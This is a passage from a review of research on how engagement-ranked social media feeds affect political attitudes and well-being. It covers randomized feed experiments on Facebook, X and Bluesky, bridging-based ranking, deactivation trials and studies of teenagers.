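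Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested something close to this with 6,488 people. They trained one model to predict which articles a person actually wanted to read and another to predict which ones that person would ideally want to read. Each participant then read an article recommended by one of the models or picked at random. The comparison below covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

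| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People found the ideal choices duller but did not regret them. This counts against the view that stated preferences are only a pose, though not decisively, because someone who believes that personal finance articles are good for them will probably also say that reading one did them good. Records of people coming back for months would be better evidence than their saying they would. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers about posts to rank them can improve retention, which suggests that at least some stated preferences last.

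The objection applies less to the study by Milli and colleagues, who asked people about a specific tweet they had just read, than to the other main study, whose questionnaire about tradition and caring left more room for aspirational answers.

Replies also complicate these comparisons. A woman who cares about refugees and spends an evening answering posts that call for their deportation is acting on her values, even though the posts contradict them. She may consider this the most worthwhile thing she does on X, in which case a feed without those posts would serve her worse. Epstein and colleagues would still count the evening as a mismatch. Milli and colleagues' survey suggests that people on the whole don't want more of the political posts the ranking selects, but it doesn't separate the posts people replied to from the ones they only read. Asking users a day later whether they were glad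 to have seen each post they had answered would help distinguish replies made out of conviction from compulsive ones.

Both main studies also cover only American users of one platform, X, which has since changed its reply weights. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's ranking relied on how long people would watch a video as well as on likes and comments. If angry replies cause the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values, a video feed that depends mostly on viewing time could have a smaller mismatch, or one with a different cause, such as videos that people dislike but keep watching.

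## Randomized changes to feeds and their political effects

To test whether the posts in people's feeds change their politics, researchers alter the feeds of randomly chosen people for some weeks, leave everyone else's alone and give both groups the same survey. Chance decides who gets which feed, so if the groups' attitudes then differ by more than luck would explain, the feed is the likely cause. Asking people about the posts they see can't establish this effect.

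The largest randomized experiments on feeds detected no effect on political attitudes. Several newer ones have found small effects on some attitudes, mostly from changes that the first experiments did not test.

### Three experiments with Meta

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to work with outside academics to run experiments on consenting users. Three of the experiments changed participants' feeds for three months.

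In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. But the chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

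The chronological feed showed people more misinformation but less incivility. If misinformation makes people more hostile to the other party and civility makes them less so, these two changes could have cancelled out. The experiment measured only the combined effect of all the changes to the feed.

In Guess's second paper, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Facebook removed every reshared post from some people's feeds. Those people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about current events by the end of the study, although this may not hold for Facebook users in general. Their polarization did not change detectably. The participants were heavy users, according to Iyer. People with unaltered feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and people without reshares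 spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut their time by only about 5%.

The third experiment tested whether feeds make people more partisan by mostly showing them their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among 23,377 participants, such posts made up 53.7% of the normal feed and 36.2% of the altered one. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, while posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed.

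Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect on any of the eight attitudes they tested, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None of the 272 results they checked for subgroups, such as strong ideologues or people who had previously seen the most like-minded content, was statistically significant. People whose feeds were altered did become more likely to react to a like-minded post when they saw one.

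A related experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users tested the effect of removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

### What "no effect" means here

These experiments were precise. The one on like-minded sources could detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations (SD). That is about half a degree on the 100-point party thermometer, if the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties has an SD of 25 points. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight attitudes.

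The change was also small, at least in political content. On a typical day, the average participant with a normal feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average participant with the altered feed saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. But only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw was about politics. If that figure applied to these posts too, the experiment removed about four political posts from like-minded sources a day, and participants could still encounter politics through television, family and other apps.

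Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed people. They warn that an increase could polarize people even though the reduction did not make them less polarized. They also could not measure how years of using Facebook had already affected the participants, although they found no sign that the effect of the reduction depended on how long someone had been a member.

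### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

The dispute over the chronological-feed study concerns the ranked feed used for comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment. The company wanted to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes, and the public still doesn't know when most of them took effect or what each one did.

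Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta data to track views of more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 until the following March, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The drop overlapped with about seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), which is still 22% less than in the chronological feed. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes covered about half of the experiment. The calculation is also rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

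The objection therefore weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. Its bearing on polarization is less clear. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer than usual, comparing it with the chronological feed would understate the harm that ranking normally does. But Bagchi and colleagues did not re-examine anyone's attitudes. The objection applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably reached both.

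Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not have known from this that the ranking had changed partway through the study. The argument has since widened. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two academics who worked on the Meta project, objects that the original papers never mentioned the emergency changes and that relying on a company's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

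Under the project's terms, the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a professor the project engaged to evaluate the collaboration, nonetheless concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its feed ranking to look better while researchers were studying it, but they offer no evidence that Meta did so.

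### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiments had already been using a ranked feed, so the chronological-feed study could test only the effect of turning ranking off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning it on and of turning it off, without X's help.

In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Some people in each group therefore switched feeds, and the rest kept the one they had.

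Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The switch made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. It also led them to give more priority to issues such as immigration and crime.

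Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. That group was three times as large, at 3,759 people, so a shift of 0.12 SD back to the left would have been easy to detect. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization or which party people identified with.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow:

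1. The ranked feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. In 2023 it favoured political activists over news outlets, and conservative posts somewhat more than liberal ones.
2. Some people follow the accounts they discover this way. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones.
3. Those accounts then appear in the person's chronological feed as well. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts.
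4. Anyone who later switches the algorithm off keeps following these accounts, so much of its influence remains.

The Meta results therefore have two possible explanations. Ranking may never have affected people's politics, or it may have affected them years earlier by shaping whom they follow. In either case, switching it off should do little or nothing. The 2020 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its chronological feed contained posts from friends, pages and groups that people had gathered while using Facebook's recommendations.

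The mechanism better explains why the effect lasts than why it appeared. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following any conservative account by only 3.7 points, from 8.0% to 11.7%. Even if each of those extra people had moved a full standard deviation to the right, the average would have moved by 0.037 SD. Others may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed, but much of the 0.12 SD effect probably came from reading the ranked feed for seven weeks. The account data also cover fewer than half of the people who started on the chronological feed.

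People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The researchers adjusted for these differences and the results held, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one sees. A cleaner test would give new users either a ranked or a chronological feed from their first day, follow them for a year, and then switch half of each group to the other feed.

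Engagement ranking may not always move people to the right, despite this result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative content, and that it could favour other views elsewhere. Opinion shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. The sample was too small to be sure of this pattern, but if it is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties' opinions without making them dislike each other more.

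### Changing how much hostility people see

Switching users to a chronological feed changes the whole feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only users' exposure to posts the researchers suspected were harmful. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

The study's browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight themes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The system flagged any post that expressed at least four themes. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days, when the extension changed nothing. For the next seven days, it moved flagged posts far down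 the feed for some participants and, for others, added flagged posts from their own political side. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment. On a scale of 0 to 100, those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Seeing fewer flagged posts also reduced the anger and sadness people reported while scrolling, and seeing more increased them, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

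Both estimates of warmth are imprecise. The confidence interval for seeing fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be nearly zero or twice the estimate. The first treatment cut exposure by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. That could be chance, or posts from one's own side attacking the other side may have more influence than the rest. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the two-degree effect would have lasted.

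The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that engagement ranking has this effect, which depends on how many more of these posts the ranking shows. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that flagged posts drew no more than other political posts. This suggests that an engagement-ranked feed would show more hostile political posts mainly because it would show more political posts in general. But a year earlier, Milli and colleagues had found that the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were more hostile than those in its chronological feed.

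### Bridging-based ranking

Engagement ranking rewards a post for approval from any user, while bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would like one post, while 45% of each would like another. In an evenly split audience, the first post would have the higher average approval, 50% to 45%. A bridging rule that scored each post by its approval in the party that liked it less would put the second far ahead, 45% to 10%.

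Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest test of such ideas. They held a competition for new ranking methods, picked three of the entries and added two methods of their own:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
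- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions or conservatives took liberal ones.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

A browser extension applied the five methods to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The study included 9,386 Americans, 2,729 of whom kept their normal feeds. Together, the methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which would reverse about two and a half years of its average rise in the United States. "Add News" had the largest effect, at 0.044 SD, followed by "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" at 0.042 SD.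 The other three methods had no significant effect individually.

People in the five groups felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The gap between these feelings therefore narrowed partly because people became less enthusiastic about their own party, which may or may not be what someone worried about polarization wants.

The evidence for the fall in polarization is moderate. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the result passed only the usual 5% threshold. Ten independent tests of an intervention with no effect would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that good. However, all five methods moved polarization in the same direction, although they share a control group, so their results are not independent. An earlier experiment by Ro'ee Levy, which asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing political side, also found an effect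 of about 0.03 SD.

The new feeds did not consistently reduce the time users spent on the platforms. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The exception on X was Diverse Approval, the method closest to the bridging rule above, which reduced active time. Stray and colleagues conclude that a company can't assume its current ranking is the best available, even for its own business.

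Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on average. The drop came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts they may have wanted. The method that reduced polarization most also worsened users' reported experiences most. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization nearly as much without significantly worsening users' experiences. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

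### A test on Bluesky

Bluesky let researchers write their own engagement ranking instead of guessing how a company's worked. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment led by William Brady, in which 2,000 American users received one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic posts and people who posted constantly.

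Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, a perception that could change without any change in people's own feelings. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed.

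A calmer feed may give people too rosy a picture of political discussion. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking led participants to overestimate how normal it was to post moralized, emotional political content. A bridging algorithm reduced this content but led them to underestimate how normal some of it was.

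### Putting the results together

| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | People and length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | About 44,000, three months | No detectable change in attitudes |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | Drawn from 193,880 volunteers, three months | No detectable change in polarization |
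| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377, three months | No detectable change in eight attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 1,206, seven weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 3,759, seven weeks | No detectable change |
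| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer hostile political posts | 727, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | More hostile political posts | 529, one week | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five prosocial methods | 9,386, six months | Affective polarization 0.027 SD lower |
| Northwestern University | Bluesky, 2024 | Engagement ranking compared with chronological | 2,000 across three feeds, eight weeks | Users saw their network as more hostile |

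The findings of "effect" and "no effect" conflict less than they appear to. The chronological-feed study on Facebook had enough participants to reliably detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 SD, so it had a fair chance of missing one of 0.027 SD. The experiment on like-minded sources was sensitive enough that it probably would have detected a change of that size, but it altered whose posts people saw rather than how hostile the posts were. Stray and colleagues also mention laboratory studies on simulated platforms, including work by Liu and colleagues on YouTube-style recommendations, and judge the results of these studies inconclusive.

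Effects on policy opinions also differ from effects on feelings about parties. Policy opinions clearly shifted only when researchers switched X's algorithm on, and nobody has run that test on Facebook. Feelings about the other party changed only when researchers targeted the tone or sources of posts.

The original charge was that engagement-ranked feeds make people dislike the other party more than chronological feeds would. Two of these teams compared how people felt about the parties after using the platforms' own ranked or chronological feeds, and neither detected a difference. The positive results support a different claim, that someone could design a feed that leaves people slightly less hostile than today's feeds do. A platform could have good reason to adopt such a feed even if its current ranking is no worse than a chronological one.

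### What changing individual feeds leaves out

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they miss network-wide effects. A user with a chronological feed still sees posts from friends who are reacting to what a ranked feed showed them. Iyer lists this among the explanations that Guess and colleagues offered for their null result. This spillover makes the two groups more alike than the users of two separate platforms would be, which pushes the measured effect towards zero.

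If people also pass their changed attitudes on, the effect on a whole population could be much larger than on one person. Suppose a new feed directly reduces each person's polarization by d, and that each reduction leads to a further reduction of r times its size among the people they talk to, and so on. The total is then

d + rd + r²d + … = d ÷ (1 − r)

If d is 0.027 SD, the total effect is 0.034 SD when r is 0.2 and 0.27 SD when r is 0.9. An experiment on scattered individuals estimates d but provides almost no information about r. Stray and colleagues expect the network-wide effect to be larger than the one they measured, because in related experiments people who became less polarized went on to like and share posts that were less polarizing.

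How creators respond to a ranking change may matter even more. Politicians won't rewrite their speeches because of an experiment on 9,386 people's feeds, but some European parties said they had changed their policies after Facebook's 2018 update. If a large platform adopted bridging-based ranking, politicians and journalists might write more constructively to reach people. They might also learn which phrases the software rates as compassionate and add them to the same attacks.

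The extensions used by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues worked only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Someone who did three-quarters of their scrolling on a phone would have seen the altered feed only a quarter of the time. If the effect is proportional to exposure, altering the feed on both devices would have affected that person four times as much.

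Past exposure is harder to deal with, because no experiment can undo the years people have already spent on a ranked feed. Stray and colleagues put the rise in American affective polarization at about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. In the extreme case where social media now caused all of that rise, and the effect built up evenly, three months would add 0.15 degrees, or 0.006 SD if the standard deviation is 25 points. That is too small for even the experiment on like-minded sources, which could detect 0.019 SD. It would have needed about ten times as many people, since halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times the sample. The extreme case is unrealistic because the rise began long before Facebook existed, but three-month experiments on existing users can't rule it out.

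Platforms could measure some of these effects by changing the feed for everyone in some cities and nobody in others, so that most friends would have the same kind of feed. Creators with national audiences would still write for the old ranking, so testing their response would mean changing the ranking for a whole country or language. That leaves very few cases to compare. A company that changed its ranking in five countries and kept it in five others would have only ten cases, even with millions of users in each, and an election or a war in one country could affect the results more than the new ranking did.

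## Randomized trials of leaving or limiting social media

Deactivation studies test whether people feel better without a platform. Adults feel slightly better, yet they still want to be paid to stay off it. Because these studies remove the whole platform, they cannot show whether its ranking causes harm.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports the best-known trial, which the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues ran before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a random selection of those who had asked for less than $102. People who left became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less depressed and less anxious, and their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less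 about politics. Their views on policy became less polarized, but their feelings about the two parties did not change significantly. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, reviews these results in a chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026).

Allcott then helped run a much larger trial as part of the 2020 collaboration with Meta. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The trial therefore measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Participants could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp.

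After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. An effect of 0.060 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and is about 22% of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. In a separate 2024 paper on the same trial, the team found effects on polarization close to zero.

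The effects may be larger for some people than the average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD when they left Instagram. The estimates for young men and for older people of either sex were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the differences between the four Instagram groups narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Heavy users of either platform did not gain significantly more than lighter users.

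About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. Among them, people who left Instagram spent 20 minutes less on it each day and spent all of that time on other apps. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes less on it each day but only nine minutes less on their phones overall. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and other apps, some of which also rank by engagement. If all such feeds did the same harm, replacing one with another would reveal very little of it.

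### Pooled results and their critics

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140. The precision-weighted average was 0.11 SD, about twice what the much larger 2020 trial found. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a report on a trial during the 2022 French presidential election, pools the Facebook deactivation studies and estimates a benefit of 0.05 SD.

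The psychologist Christopher Ferguson drew a more sceptical conclusion in 2024 after pooling 27 experiments of several kinds. He found an average benefit of about 0.09 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks with ones lasting several weeks. People may feel worse for the first few days after giving up a habit, so short trials could lower the average. Ferguson's average is larger than the French one, so these researchers disagree less about the likely size of the effect than about how certain it is that the effect exists.

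Expectation effects, which Meta blamed for the results of its Project Mercury pilot, could make leaving look better than it is. Everyone in the 2020 trial left for at least a week, which should have reduced this problem but could not remove it. Expectations may have contributed to the result for young women because it matches a common worry about Instagram, although the trial took place a year before the leak of Instagram's surveys drew wide attention to that worry.

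The volunteers were also unusual. Fewer than one in 500 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main analysis. People who depend on Facebook for work or family news may have refused to leave for $25 a week, and they might have felt worse without it. Five extra weeks away are also weak evidence of the effect of ten years on the platform.

These weaknesses are serious, but studies without random assignment have worse ones. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual methods for such studies to their own data, comparing heavier users with lighter ones and following the same people over time. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

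### Asking for money to feel better

After a month off Facebook, participants in the 2018 trial asked for a median of $86 to stay off for another month, down from $100 beforehand. Sunstein finds this puzzling because, if the month had been better than usual, they should have been willing to stay off for another without pay.

Sunstein's own surveys also found a puzzlingly large gap between what people would pay to use Facebook and what they would need to be paid to stop. In a pilot with 439 Facebook users, he asked some the first question and others the second. The median answers were $1 and $59 a month, and 46% of the first group would have paid nothing. In a larger survey, the medians for Facebook users were $5 and $99. People generally ask more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, but usually only about twice as much. Sunstein suspects that many users consider their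 time on these platforms wasted. He also thinks some were protesting at being asked to pay for something that had always been free, so the $1 and $5 probably understate what the site is worth to them.

One explanation for the $86 is that people's demands reflect habit and weak self-control, like the impulsive self in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for both in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some people to cut down, and these people still used social media less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is partly a habit. They offered others a tool for limiting their own future use, and these people used it and cut down substantially, which people with full self-control would have had no reason to do. The researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

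That leaves more than two-thirds of use to explain, and some of it may be worth the drawbacks to users. A woman who follows her brother's illness through a family group on Facebook may sleep worse for it and still want to stay in the group. A questionnaire about mood would record the lost sleep but not the reason she accepts it. Participants in the 2018 trial lost political knowledge as well as contact with people, and they may have valued both above a gain of 0.09 SD in well-being. They may also not have noticed such a small gain, or may have adjusted too little from their earlier figure of $100.

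### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Another explanation is that people stay because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Real money depended on the answers, so students who exaggerated could miss out on a deal they wanted. The averages below come from the team's later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

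| Arrangement for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if researchers asked the other participants to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |
| Share of users who would rather pay than keep the platform on campus | 60% | 46% |

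The first and third rows are compatible. Let A be the value of using TikTok when everyone else does, and B the value of staying off it when everyone else is on it, both compared with a campus that has no TikTok. The price a student asks to leave alone is the difference between them:

A − B = 55

The average user would pay $24 to have TikTok gone from campus, so A is −24 and B must be −79. TikTok makes that student $24 worse off, but being the only one without it would make them $79 worse off, so keeping the app is sensible. For Instagram, A is −6 and B is −53. A student can be in this position without being addicted, weak-willed or mistaken about anything.

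A deactivation study measures the effect of leaving a platform while one's friends stay on it. If people are unhappy after leaving partly because they feel left out, the trial understates how much better off they would be if everyone left. Multiplying $86 by the number of American Facebook users would also be a wrong measure of the site's benefit to the country, since some of that $86 may reflect a wish to avoid being excluded.

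Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished they could shut down. Of these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok named it as their main motive. But if students stayed mainly because of one another, the payment they required to leave should have dropped sharply when the others left too. It fell by only 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram (second row of the table). Students may have expected most of the others to refuse to leave, or they may have liked the videos.

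Bursztyn and colleagues would have carried out the mass deactivation only if they had recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were more eager to get rid of the platform. The sample was also self-selected, since roughly half of those who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. General dislike of phones or technology companies does not seem to explain the results, because students valued map apps positively under the same procedure.

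Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a month-long shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted only a month in which nobody on campus was distracted. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without Instagram.

The trap does not depend on engagement ranking either, since a student can fear missing the plans her friends make in a chronological feed or a group chat.

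### Hiding toxic posts

An experiment that hides certain posts comes closer to testing the feed, because people keep their accounts and friends. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week experiment of this kind from the summer of 2022. A browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube if software predicted that at least two in ten readers would find them rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

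Jiménez-Durán described the results in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation. The 742 participants included a control group whose feeds the extension did not change. Hiding toxic posts cut daily time on Facebook by about 9% and reduced the number of advertisements people saw and clicked. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent some of the time they saved on other sites, such as Reddit. The posts they wrote also became less toxic. The platforms kept sending them as much toxic material as before, so the ranking had not adjusted even though they could no longer react to that material.

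To find out whether users were better off, the researchers showed posts of varying toxicity to 4,120 people in a separate survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. By this measure, some toxic posts made readers worse off, but the overall result was mixed. A company could therefore lose advertising revenue by removing toxic posts that its users would rather not read.

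A follow-up study, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and gave 664 people standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Symptoms unexpectedly worsened by 0.15 SD among people for whom toxic posts were hidden, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

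The researchers think the reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. An angry post from a friend is unpleasant, but it tells you what the friend is thinking about and arguing over. In line with this, the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities and organizations. The harm was 0.17 SD for those who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X. It was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends.

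This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and the central estimate is more than twice the benefit of leaving Facebook. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on well-being in a much larger trial in which one of the five feeds demoted toxic posts. In Piccardi's experiment, people felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts. The studies used different measures, so all three results could be right. But together they make it doubtful that toxic posts are the main reason people feel better when they leave.

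### Trials with teenagers

Trials provide much less evidence about teenagers. *Innovations in Practice*, a pilot in British schools, covered 82 adolescents aged 13 to 18. For 21 days, 26 gave up smartphones and social media, another 26 did the same but received a basic phone, and 30 carried on as usual. At the end, one or both of the first two groups showed tentative improvements in sleep, depressive symptoms, stress and working memory, but these had disappeared two months later.

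With groups this small, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 SD or larger, more than ten times the average effect for adults who left Facebook. The pilot was designed to test whether teenagers would tolerate such a break, and 87% stayed to the end. It also took away the whole smartphone, so even a clear improvement could have come from losing games, group chats or a screen beside the bed.

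In July 2026 the British government published a larger study, *Social Media Intervention Research 2026*, which the research firm Savanta conducted for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Savanta interviewed 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a month of restrictions in May. It allocated families to groups partly by preference, so the study is not a randomized trial. Some families then switched to a different restriction because they could not keep to their original one.

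The three restrictions had different drawbacks:

- A limit of 15 minutes a day on each app was the one teenagers broke most often, since it could cut them off in the middle of a conversation.
- A curfew from 9pm to 7am was the easiest to enforce and brought the most consistent reports of better sleep, but many teenagers simply scrolled earlier in the evening.
- Deleting the apps helped with concentration and family time, but cost teenagers the most contact with friends. Their first week resembled withdrawal, with irritability and distress that later eased.

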